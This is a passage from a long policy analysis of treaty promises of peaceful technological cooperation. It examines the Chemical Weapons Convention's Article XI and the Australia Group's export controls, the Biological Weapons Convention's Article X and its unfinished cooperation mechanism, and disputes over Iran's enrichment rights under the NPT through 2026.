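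A government that refuses a sale on these grounds notifies the other members in confidence. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, a member that receives an application for essentially the same sale should consult the government that refused before approving it. The member may still approve the sale. This policy prevents a buyer from trying one exporting country after another until one agrees, and it protects cautious exporters from losing business to careless ones. But one official's mistake can also make dozens of other governments hesitate. The buyer may never learn the reason, and the group does not notify the buyer's government.

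Members keep these notices secret, so nobody outside the group can count its refusals. Governments that publish totals for dual-use goods generally report refusing no more than a few per cent of applications. Suppliers can cite these figures as evidence that controls barely affect peaceful trade, and for most buyers that is probably true.

But we can learn little from an overall rate about how the countries that complain are treated. A government could approve nearly everything for Switzerland and nearly nothing for Iran and still report a low refusal rate. The figures also leave out sellers who never apply because they expect a refusal, and buyers who give up after months of delay. A fair test would need applications and refusals sorted by destination, product and reason, which no supplier group publishes. Goodman sees little empirical evidence of harm from export controls, but that is partly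 because the exporters keep this information secret.

### The promise of 1992 and the Senate's condition

Non-aligned states at the chemical weapons talks argued that Article XI would prohibit barriers to peaceful chemical trade, and many expected the Australia Group's controls to end. On 6 August 1992, in the last weeks of the negotiations, Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, told the Conference on Disarmament on the group's behalf that its members committed to reviewing their controls in light of how the convention was implemented, "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties that fully complied.

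The statement helped to reassure governments that were deciding whether to accept the text. But it promised only a review, with no deadline, and left each exporter to judge whether a buyer's country was in full compliance. International courts can hold a government to a public declaration if it clearly meant to bind itself. On that basis, a buyer could probably have claimed that the members owed it a genuine review, but not that they had to lift any particular control.

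Less than five years later, the members gave the United States an assurance to the opposite effect. On 24 April 1997 the US Senate approved ratification of the CWC by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Some senators had feared that Article XI would oblige the United States to sell chemical technology to countries such as Iran. One condition, on the Australia Group, required the president to certify before ratification that nothing in the convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls, and that national restrictions on chemical trade were fully compatible with Article XI.2.

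The president also had to certify that every member of the Australia Group had officially assured the United States, at the highest diplomatic level, that it agreed the group's controls were compatible with the convention and would maintain them against non-members. President Clinton certified this the next day, four days before the convention entered into force. The Senate also declared that a collapse or substantial weakening of the group's controls would be a "fundamental change in circumstances", which in treaty law is a possible ground for withdrawal.

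A government could keep both promises only if its review left its controls against non-members in place. The 1992 statement was public and addressed to all the negotiating states, whereas the 1997 assurances went to one government. But that government was the most powerful exporter and had made the assurances a condition of joining the treaty. Buyers had no comparable leverage, and many had already ratified by April 1997.

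### What the complaints achieved

When Cuba ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that unilateral restrictions on another party's peaceful chemical trade were incompatible with the convention's object and purpose. In its own declaration on ratifying that year, Iran called for "exclusive and non-transparent regimes" in chemical trade to be disbanded, and reserved a right to withdraw if other parties imposed restrictions incompatible with the convention. India, Pakistan and other developing countries pressed for similar changes within the OPCW. Zanders and French report that Central African states had great reservations about the Australia Group continuing once the convention was in force.

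The complainants could all cite Article XI, but they had different problems, and no single change would have satisfied them all. Iran had suffered Iraq's chemical attacks and then became a main target of the controls that followed. Cuba was most concerned about the American embargo, which has little to do with chemical weapons, so abolishing the Australia Group would not have lifted it. The Central African states wanted development help at least as much as freer trade.

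The OPCW's members never agreed on whether the Australia Group's controls violate Article XI. In December 2011 the annual conference of parties instead adopted a decision on the components of an "agreed framework" for carrying out the article. The decision called for stronger national capacity in peaceful chemistry, more contact among scientists and industry associations, better OPCW cooperation programmes, and easier exchange of chemicals, equipment and information. It did not name the Australia Group or require any government to lift a control.

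The practical results have been courses, workshops, research support and help for laboratories. These benefit chemists in poorer countries, and the OPCW can provide them without asking exporting states to change their laws. But the complainants had originally wanted limits on export controls, and they mostly got access to training, which would not have helped a factory refused a reactor vessel in 2010 to buy one in 2012.

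No government is known to have removed an export control because Article XI of the CWC required it. The Australia Group has often revised its lists, and its scope is much wider than when it began. Its guidelines commit members, in accordance with Article XI and Article X of the BWC, not to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons activities or terrorism. Taken literally, those words protect very little, since products are put on dual-use lists because they could contribute. A promise not to impede trade that is "unlikely to contribute" would have protected more.

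The criticism probably made the group somewhat more open. Brockmann describes efforts to counter its image as a secret, cartel-like club by publishing its lists, its guidelines and the factors it considers before adding an item. Manufacturers can now find out in advance which products need a licence, but not why a licence was refused.

India eventually dealt with the problem by joining the Australia Group in 2018. To join, a country must control everything on the group's lists, enforce those controls with penalties, and get every member's consent. It must also make, export or tranship the listed goods, so a country that only buys them cannot join. Such a country can declare that it follows the group's guidelines, as Kazakhstan did in 2015, but this gives it no vote and no assurance of membership later.

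### Two readings of Article XI

Developing countries argue that the convention already contains an export control system in its three schedules, so additional controls between parties are incompatible with the convention. The schedules restrict trade mainly with states outside the treaty, whereas the Australia Group's controls in principle apply equally to parties and non-parties, as Zanders and French note. The group's lists also overlap only partly with the schedules. Chemicals that only the group lists include sodium cyanide, which mines use to extract gold, and hydrogen fluoride, which factories use to make refrigerants.

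Suppliers answer that their controls carry out the duty in Article I of the CWC not to assist anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons. The Australia Group's guidelines cite that article and the equivalent duty in the BWC. Article VI.2 of the CWC supports the suppliers even more strongly. It requires each party to take the necessary measures to ensure that toxic chemicals and their ingredients are transferred only for permitted purposes, whether or not the schedules list them. The schedules were therefore never a complete list of dangerous exports. An exporter that knowingly sold sodium cyanide to a weapons programme could not defend itself by pointing out that the chemical is unscheduled.

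The suppliers are therefore right that requiring a licence is compatible with the convention, but their argument does not justify every refusal. Article VI.2 covers chemicals but not equipment such as reactor vessels. The duty not to assist weapons programmes can justify refusing a sale that carries a real risk of diversion, but not a refusal meant to protect a domestic industry or punish a foreign government. The US Senate went too far in its condition by claiming a right to restrict chemical exports for foreign policy reasons, whatever Article XI.2 provides.

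The preference members give each other is also hard to reconcile with the suppliers' argument. The United States, for instance, lets exporters send many listed chemicals to other members of the group without a licence. Members' own effective controls are a fair reason to treat them differently, because they lower the risk that goods will be passed on. But a non-member with equally good controls should then get the same treatment. Brockmann mentions Singapore and the Philippines, neither of which belongs to the group, as states with advanced control systems that include the group's lists.

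On the better reading, Article XI allows exporters to require licences and to refuse a sale when they have specific grounds for suspicion, but not to have a standing policy of refusing a party that complies with the convention. Zanders and French see the difference between the two positions as a matter of degree. They suggest that buying countries voluntarily be more open about their chemical industries, and that exporters give more weight to why those countries joined the convention. This would help with honest disagreements about risk, but an exporter with other motives would have no reason to respond.

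### The General Assembly resolutions

In 2021 China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, where exporters have no veto. The Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states that took part supported it. It adopted further resolutions with the same title in 2022 and 2024.

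The resolutions are milder than the campaign around them. According to a 2022 United Nations report, the first urges states to take concrete measures to promote cooperation, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". China's representative complained of unreasonable restrictions on developing countries' access to technology when introducing the second in committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and an exporter that believes its controls carry out its treaty duties could comply with this one without changing anything.

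Exporters opposed the resolutions anyway, because they objected to the purpose more than the text. Brockmann writes that many states saw the resolutions as an attack on the supplier groups. Western governments argued that the resolutions would undermine controls that they believe make peaceful trade easier. All 42 states in the Australia Group voted against or abstained each time. Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against in 2024. India, once a leading critic of the group, abstained on all three resolutions. Kazakhstan, which follows the group's guidelines without being a member, voted for all three.

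The list of sponsors weakens the claim that this was simply a case of importing states opposing exporting states. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) named 27 sponsors of the first text. Four of them (Belarus, China, Kazakhstan and Russia) belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China has its own licensing rules for exports such as gallium and rare earths. Another sponsor, Syria, is a clear example of why a supplier might refuse chemicals to a treaty party. The OPCW's members had suspended its voting rights that April over its use of chemical weapons.

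Still, the sponsors alone do not account for the votes. Brockmann attributes the support to older grievances among developing countries, including over unilateral sanctions and particular licensing decisions, and also sees the resolutions as a symptom of the technological rivalry between China and the United States. As more governments openly use export controls for economic advantage, they find it harder to defend every control as a measure against weapons.

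China brought the resolution back in autumn 2026, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 31 October, Beijing time. According to the foreign ministry's summary in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the resolution calls on states to avoid restrictive measures inconsistent with their own international obligations. This resembles the incompatibility test in Article XI and has the same weakness, because each exporter decides what its obligations allow.

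The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the majority was large but gave no figures. He linked the resolution to AI, arguing that AI's rapid development was widening the technological gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned the use of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

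### Naming the exporters

A clause that bars a treaty's agency from hampering development has no effect on a supplier group, because the agency does not issue export licences. To limit export controls, the clause must bind the parties in their own licensing decisions. Article XI of the CWC is meant to do this and mentions restrictions in "any international agreements", but the Australia Group has no founding agreement, so its members can describe their controls as national laws that happen to be similar. A drafter could address this by covering restrictions "in national law or coordinated with other states, formally or informally".

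Exporting countries will resist those words. The Senate's condition shows that a legislature may demand protection for a supplier group before approving a treaty, and a treaty without the main exporters cannot control much. Talks on AI would face the same difficulty, since governments already restrict exports of advanced chips under their own laws.

A drafter who cannot get a direct limit on refusals could ask for rules that leave the decision with the exporter but make it easier to challenge:

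- The exporter tells the buyer's government, in confidence, which category of risk led to the refusal, without revealing its intelligence.
- Each party reports its applications and refusals to the treaty's secretariat every year, by destination and type of product.
- A refusal lapses after a fixed period unless the exporter renews it.
- Parties complete any review of their controls by a set date and publish the result.

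The last rule would have let buyers enforce the Australia Group's 1992 statement. The annual figures would help both sides by showing whether exporters refuse a few suspicious buyers or whole countries.

If the treaty has inspectors, it could set a stronger rule. When inspectors have found no problem in the buyer's country, an exporter would need specific evidence about the buyer or the sale to refuse it. Exporters would probably fight this rule hardest, because they set up their own controls partly to guard against inspectors missing things, as happened in Iraq. They might accept it for ordinary goods if the treaty let them refuse to sell a small number of listed, especially dangerous goods without giving evidence.

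## Promising access without an institution: the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has no inspectors whose findings could count against an export refusal, and no agency to deliver the exchange that Article X promises. Each party therefore decides for itself how much exchange it owes and whether it has provided it. The treaty's permanent staff is the four-person Implementation Support Unit in Geneva.

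Article X met little opposition at first. The Soviet Union's allies put wording close to the NPT's into a draft in 1971, and non-aligned states added the duty to help develop and apply biology. The promise was easy to accept because it named no sum and no recipient. From 1986 onwards, the parties' review conferences called for more training, better disease surveillance and help with making vaccines, but they made nobody responsible for providing these.

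### What counts as cooperation

Western governments point to extensive laboratory training, joint research and health work abroad as proof that they carry out Article X, and say they do not block legitimate trade. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela reply that sanctions and refused export licences keep medical and biological supplies from them, which they consider a breach. Both accounts can be accurate, and Article X gives no rule for weighing help given to one country against a sale refused to another.

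In 2022 the parties could not agree on whether US-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were an example of cooperation or a violation. Russia alleged that the laboratories were part of a weapons programme. It called a consultative meeting under the BWC, then became the first party to use the right to complain to the Security Council. Ukraine and the United States answered that the laboratories did ordinary public health work, which they had documented publicly for years. Several other governments called such partnerships prime examples of Article X in practice. Accusations like Russia's may make governments wary of future partnerships, especially if no international body can vouch for them.

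The parties have tried to make cooperation more visible. In 2011 they set up a database to match offers of help with requests, and encouraged each other to report regularly on what they had done under Article X. A number of delegations consider the database underused, according to Richard Guthrie's *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025). By 2024, only 12 parties, the European Union and one international partnership had submitted reports. They had submitted 39 reports between them, while regular reporting by every party would have produced roughly a thousand.

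The request's English text used the word "biannually" for how often reports were due, and this can mean twice a year or every two years. The wording in the other five languages meant every two years. Delegates were still sorting out the discrepancy in August 2026.

### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

The parties' most serious attempt to give the BWC an institution began in 1994, when a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group's mandate covered definitions, confidence-building measures, a system to promote compliance, and specific measures to carry out Article X, so the parties negotiated inspection and access together from the start.

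Non-aligned states wanted a Cooperation Committee to consult on, monitor and review work under Article X. The most ambitious proposals would also have let it prescribe new measures and assess whether each party was meeting its obligations. The committee lost much of its support because of these powers. Potential donors had some reason to object, since the committee would have had to invent the standard by which it judged them. But a committee that could only discuss cooperation would have added little to what review conferences already did.

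Export refusals were an even harder issue. In 1994 China and several other states called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. Other proposals would have brought export controls under the protocol and created a procedure for ruling on disputed refusals. Their supporters saw the existing controls, especially those of the Australia Group, as discriminatory. They also asked why exporters would still need such controls once a verification system could check the buyer's country.

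The exporters relied on Article III of the BWC, which forbids parties to transfer the means of making biological weapons to anyone. They held that each government must fulfil this duty by its own judgement. If a committee overruled a government's refusal to export equipment that then ended up in a weapons programme, the exporter might have broken Article III by complying with the committee. Opposing states saw Article III as a shared responsibility, which the parties should apply through common rules. Most delegations accepted that export controls had some value and disagreed mainly over who should make the final decision.

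By 1999 the negotiators had drafted a great deal of text but agreed on little of it. The article on scientific exchange and technical cooperation takes up 16 pages of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Proposals for further consideration by the Chairman and Friends of the Chair* (1999). The heading of the section on Article III is in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. In March 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced the bracketed text with his own compromise draft, which included a cooperation committee.

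The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put defence and business secrets at risk. He added that amendments could not make it acceptable. The talks stopped within weeks. That December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

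The dispute over cooperation was a secondary cause of the collapse. In 2002 John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave three reasons for the rejection. Two were Mahley's objections to inspection, and the third was that proliferators could have used the protocol to undermine export controls. One of the American arguments therefore came from the fight over Article X, which had also taken up years of negotiating time. But a government that believed inspection could not work in biology would have rejected the draft even if it had contained nothing about trade. The protocol might also have failed with American support, since several non-aligned governments still thought the draft too weak on cooperation and exports.

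### The mechanism on paper

The parties next took up verification and cooperation together in 2022, at their ninth review conference. They created a Working Group to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, including these two, and gave it 60 working days over four years. They also decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. CBW Events describes agreement on this mechanism as key to reaching consensus at the conference.

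The mandate also made the second half of Article X a condition on any measures the group might propose. These measures should support science and development while "avoiding any negative impacts". Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than Article X, and no inspection system could meet it.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair circulated that October, sets out the mechanism in detail. A request for help, for example to train laboratory staff in diagnosing infections, would have to pass through five stages:

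| Stage | Who acts | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any party or group of parties | The applicant cannot prepare the project or pay its suggested share of the cost |
| Selection | A Steering Group of 20 states | One member objects, if the group decides by consensus |
| Approval | An Advisory Group of all parties, meeting for up to one day a year | Parties disagree about any project, because they must approve the whole programme as a package |
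| Payment | A voluntary fund | Donors give too little |
| Renewal | The review conference, normally every five years | The parties fail to agree on a new mandate |

The approval stage looks especially fragile. The treaty's annual Meeting of States Parties would serve as the Advisory Group, and that meeting could not hold substantive discussions in 2023 or 2024 (CBW Events, 2025). If the mechanism had existed then, its projects might have waited two years for approval. The draft is also inconsistent about the Steering Group. The main decision requires the group to work by consensus, but the group's terms of reference require only "every effort" to reach consensus.

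Each review conference would set a funding target and hold a pledging conference, but no government would have to pledge anything. The draft encourages recipients to pay 10 per cent of a project's cost, or 5 per cent if they are among the least developed countries or small island states. Compulsory contributions from all parties would pay for the Steering Group's four-day annual meeting to discuss projects, but not for the projects themselves. The draft also proposes three more posts in the Implementation Support Unit, for a total of seven.

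India reminded delegates in August 2026 that contributions to the fund were originally to be compulsory and had become voluntary in the search for consensus, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That concession weakened the mechanism's main benefit to poorer states. Donors had an argument for voluntary contributions because they wanted money to go to practical projects and could withhold it from weak ones. Under the draft, a government that provided at least 10 per cent of the target could also observe the Steering Group and speak there. A company or foundation would have to provide 20 per cent. Delegates disagreed over whether this would encourage donations or give donors too much influence.

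The mechanism would evaluate individual projects, and each recipient would have to submit a final report. These reports could show that a laboratory had received its equipment and training, but not whether the parties as a whole were meeting Article X, because the draft sets no target for what share of requests should be met or how quickly. The mechanism also could not rule on a party's compliance or on a refused export, powers that had caused much trouble in the 1990s.

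The draft includes both positions on exports without reconciling them. Its preamble recalls statements by earlier review conferences that parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. The next paragraph recalls the conferences' calls for "effective national export controls". A buyer and an exporter could therefore each cite the draft in support of their position.

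### Who held up agreement

The Working Group came close to separating cooperation from verification in December 2024. Its chair proposed that a special conference adopt the cooperation mechanism and a scientific advisory body, and that the group then concentrate on its other topics. Many delegations supported the plan, but one blocked it on the second-to-last evening of the session, and the mechanism went back into the larger package.

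In that package, agreement on any one paragraph is provisional until the parties accept the whole report. Delegates had agreed on about half the text by December 2025, when the session ended with "much reopening of old debating points" about cooperation. By the end of August 2026, the secretariat counted 93.5 per cent as agreed formally or in informal talks. The parties were further apart than this figure suggests, because the remaining text contained the most important disputes.

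Russia and Iran raised the main objections, and CBW Events reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft's direction. Iran objected even though it had long championed a cooperation committee. The draft mechanism lacked the powers over compliance and refused exports in earlier proposals, so Iran had less to lose from delay than a country that mainly wanted help with its laboratories. Russia insisted on consensus in the new bodies, which would preserve its veto there.

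The United States also objected to several parts of the draft. In February 2026 it proposed that future talks on verification cover only Articles I and II, which ban having biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Some states wanted Article X included, under the phrase "all provisions of the Convention". Others pointed out that verification might also need to cover the treaty's other prohibitions, such as the one on transfers (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). In August the United States opposed letting the fund accept money from donors that were not parties to the treaty. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

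Exports and sanctions remained the hardest subject. India and Norway brokered a paragraph on transfers, which the parties accepted once it only recalled what earlier review conferences had said. On the last afternoon of the August session, delegates argued over whether the Advisory Group "may", "should" or "will" report on the state of cooperation. The United States and Germany preferred "may" and Iran wanted "will", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Cuba asked to replace India's phrase "challenges" to cooperation with "obstacles". The wording mattered because a compulsory report on obstacles would give countries under sanctions a yearly occasion to name the governments responsible.

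When five negotiating days remained, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described transfer controls as deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". The final session opened on 7 December. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), António Guterres told the session in a video message that the treaty still had no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance. Any recommendations would go to the tenth review conference in 2027.

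### Hostage or leverage

Many supporters of verification think that linking it to Article X holds it hostage. They argue that everyone is at risk from a biological attack, so no government should make protection against one conditional on more aid or freer trade. Poorer states can answer that inspection would cost them money and expose their industries, and that the states that most want it have had decades to honour Article X voluntarily. Poorer states would also have nothing left to bargain with if they agreed to inspection first.

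The record gives some support to the poorer states' argument. The database and voluntary reports, which depended on goodwill, produced little. In 2022, when consensus on the Working Group depended on cooperation, the parties took a single conference to promise a mechanism. They then worked out its committees, fund and procedures in detail, which they had not done in the two decades after the protocol talks failed.

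But this leverage has produced texts much more often than help. More than 30 years after the Ad Hoc Group received its mandate, the parties were still discussing a voluntary fund with no money in it. Leverage also works only on a government that wants what the other side is withholding. European states want verification, so they can be pressed on cooperation. The United States rejected a verification protocol in 2001 and was questioning legally binding measures again in 2026, so a threat to block verification gives it little reason to relax its sanctions or export controls.

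For the same reason, Article X is less to blame than the hostage argument implies. American objections to inspection would have been enough on their own to end the protocol talks. In the current negotiations, disputes over consensus, the powers of annual meetings and the legal status of verification have all caused delay, and none of them is a demand for aid. The draft would only create another working group to discuss inspections, with a report due by the eleventh review conference, expected in 2032. Each side has therefore been withholding something fairly modest, more talks on verification in one case and a voluntary fund in the other.

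The hostage argument is stronger as a description of how the link affects countries that need help. At the August session, Uganda's delegate noted the country's many disease outbreaks and insisted that affected regions be represented on the scientific body. Such a country could use better diagnostic laboratories whatever happens to sanctions on Iran or to verification, but because everything is in one package, it has to wait until both issues are settled.

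Linkage may also drive away the states it is meant to influence. CBW Events reports that individual delegates wondered whether another forum would be better for strengthening biological weapons controls. An obvious candidate was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. If work on investigations moved there, poorer states would lose their bargaining position without getting the fund.

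### Paying for access separately

Drafters who want a promise of access to be effective should settle these matters in the treaty itself, while governments still need each other's signatures. Leaving them to a later conference lets any party reopen the bargain.

The promise of access needs its own budget, with a minimum funded by compulsory contributions and voluntary donations on top. Donors will resist, and making contributions compulsory doesn't guarantee payment, since some BWC parties are already years behind with theirs. But a small fixed sum would let the programme start without waiting for a pledging conference. Approving projects one at a time, by a large majority if necessary, would prevent a dispute over one country's laboratory from delaying other countries' projects.

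It also needs a measure of delivery that both sides can check. The secretariat could publish how many eligible requests it received, how many it met within a year and why it turned down the rest. Total spending is a poor measure on its own, because a donor could meet the target with projects nobody had requested. Refused exports should have a separate record. Otherwise a government could present a training course as compensation for refusing to export a vaccine plant, or a country under sanctions could dismiss every course as irrelevant.

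Finally, the programme needs a timetable that does not depend on progress with inspections. It could open within a year of the treaty's entry into force and continue unless the parties vote to end it. Members that violate the treaty could lose access, to preserve an incentive to comply, but a deadlock over new inspection rules should not affect anyone's projects. This arrangement disadvantages states that hope to use verification as leverage later, so they have reason to insist on a larger budget at the start. If the drafters leave out the budget, the measure or the timetable, they should expect governments to trade access against verification, as the BWC's parties have done since 1995.

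## Deciding who settles disputes and what overrides the clause: Iran's case

The parties to the BWC judge their own compliance because they never gave that power to anyone else. By contrast, the IAEA's board, the UN Security Council and several NPT review conferences have taken up Iran's nuclear programme since 2003, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and 2026. Yet no body has ruled on whether Article IV of the NPT entitles Iran to enrich uranium. Governments decided narrower questions, such as whether Iran had declared its work and whether it should stop for a time, and what Iran could do with its right depended on those decisions.

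### The undeclared work

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building at Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach, because the reporting rule that then applied to Iran required it to give the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Inspectors found clearer breaches in 2003. Iran had failed to report importing about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, testing centrifuges with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002, and separating a small amount of plutonium. That November the IAEA reported that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and had concealed many parts of its nuclear work. Iran broke its safeguards agreement by hiding the work, most of which it could have done openly under safeguards.

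Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. In the Paris agreement of November 2004, they acknowledged that the suspension was a voluntary step to build confidence, not a legal obligation. In August 2005 Iran resumed part of the suspended work, converting uranium as a step towards making the gas that centrifuges use. On 24 September the IAEA's board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that Iran's failures to report amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006.

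The board's finding was about Iran's reporting and did not settle whether Iran could enrich uranium. Western governments argued that a state that had hidden its work for so long could not expect others to believe its purpose was peaceful. Iran answered that it was correcting the failures and that a reporting offence could not take away an inalienable right. The wording of Article IV supported Iran on this point, but the 2000 review conference had tied the right to safeguards.

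### How the Security Council overrode the right

On 31 July 2006 the Council adopted Resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, and gave it a month to comply. Resolution 1737, of 23 December, repeated the demand, extended it to heavy-water projects and barred other states from supplying equipment for any of this work. It exempted equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, such as the one Russia was building at Bushehr. Iran could therefore still generate nuclear electricity, but only with imported fuel.

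Both resolutions recalled in their preambles that NPT parties have a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council could acknowledge the right and still order Iran to stop exercising part of it, because the order rested on the UN Charter. Article 25 of the Charter requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, members' Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement.

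Iran could have obeyed the Council without breaching the NPT, which allows enrichment but does not require it. Its duty to comply therefore rested mainly on Article 25 of the Charter. Article 103 mattered more to suppliers. A government with a duty under Article IV of the NPT to facilitate nuclear exchange with Iran now also had a Charter duty to withhold certain equipment, and under Article 103 the Charter duty prevailed.

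The savings clause could not protect Iran from this, because the clause governs only how states read the NPT. The International Court of Justice had faced a similar conflict in 1992, in a case arising from the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try the two suspects itself, while the Council had ordered it to hand them over. The court refused Libya interim protection because the Council's decision appeared to prevail under Article 103.

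Iran objected that its programme threatened nobody and that the Council had exceeded its powers. It had a point about procedure, because Article 39 of the Charter requires a finding of a threat to the peace before compulsory measures, and neither resolution expressly made one. But the Council cited the articles that apply once such a finding is made, and no court has general authority to annul its decisions. Iran kept enriching, and by 2010 the Council had adopted four more resolutions.

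The Council had at least described its demand as a suspension, and Resolution 1737 promised to end the sanctions once Iran complied. But the resolution left the Council to decide when Iran had complied, so any permanent member could prevent Iran from lawfully resuming enrichment.

### A deal about conduct

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich within limits, most of which were to expire after 10 or 15 years. According to its preamble, carrying out the deal would let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy" under the NPT. The deal did not specify whether that right included enrichment, and it stated that nothing in it should set a precedent for rights and obligations under the treaty. Iranian officials could tell their public that the major powers had accepted enrichment, while American officials could say that they had accepted only a limited programme.

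Leaving the law open made agreement possible, and for a few years it did no harm. But when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, Iran could not point to any settled right, although the IAEA was reporting that it complied with the deal, as Grenada Chronicle notes. Complaints under the deal could go to a joint commission, a meeting of foreign ministers and an optional three-member panel whose opinion was not binding, but none of these could order the United States to return.

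Iran sued the United States under a different agreement, their 1955 treaty of friendship. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports to Iran of medicine, food and parts for aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. Iran began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in 2019. After the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran declared that it would no longer observe the limits on enrichment.

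### The return of UN sanctions

Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, contained a mechanism called snapback. Any participant could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted (Global Issues, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A permanent member, which can normally veto new sanctions, could therefore veto continued relief instead.

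Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. Iran's foreign minister offered inspectors limited access to enrichment sites, but the Europeans wanted full access, an account of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and direct talks between Iran and the United States, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. China and Russia proposed extending the deal by six months. Their draft got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)).

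Britain holds that snapback was complete on 28 September 2025, bringing back into force six earlier resolutions that together ban Iranian enrichment. Russia maintains that nobody validly triggered the mechanism and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The British reading fits the text better, because the resolution required only that a participant notify the Council of something it "believes" to be significant non-performance. But this meant that nobody independent had to agree that Iran was in breach, or consider whether the American withdrawal excused it.

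The permanent members therefore disagree about which law currently binds Iran, and none of them has to submit that disagreement to a judge.

### Attacks on inspected sites

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran had failed since 2019 to give the agency "technically credible answers" about them, according to Newsday. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. The targets included the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which Iran had declared and IAEA inspectors had been visiting.

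Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed in Cairo to resume inspections, but it stopped carrying out the agreement when the UN sanctions returned, PBS reported. A second American and Israeli war began on 28 February 2026. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 8 April, but the talks that followed stalled over demands for "zero uranium enrichment" and for Iran to send its uranium enriched to 60 per cent abroad (Rudaw). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that month that the 2015 deal could not be the starting point for a new one (UN News, *2015 nuclear deal ‘no basis’ for any new agreement with Iran*, 2026).

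Under a deal in June, Iran's highly enriched uranium was to be diluted, but the two sides disputed when inspectors could return (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By early September the United States was destroying Iranian oil tankers and Iran was striking American targets in Jordan.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, notes that the board had last done so 20 years earlier and that Russia and China could veto any action. The four governments that proposed the resolution said that the IAEA's statute had obliged the board to report as soon as it found non-compliance. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they list the meetings at which the board had put off the report to give Iran more time. The board had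 enough political discretion to delay a mandatory step for 15 months, and it used that discretion mostly in Iran's favour.

Iran argued that inspections were impossible during a war. The four governments replied that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out and that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement. They are right that the agreement has no exception for war. But a government under attack has an obvious reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, and the NPT has no rule about attacks on plants under inspection. As a result, the IAEA cannot verify what happened to the uranium, although it believes that more than 200 kilograms of the most enriched material remains at one site.

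The Security Council responded differently in June 1981, when Israel destroyed a safeguarded reactor near Baghdad. In Resolution 487, it unanimously condemned the attack, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for that resolution, but in 2025 it was one of the countries that attacked Iran, and its veto could block any similar resolution.

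### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties had a chance to respond when 130 of them met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The United States began by objecting to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Many governments wanted the final document to mention the board's finding of non-compliance, while Iran and others wanted it to condemn the attacks on safeguarded sites.

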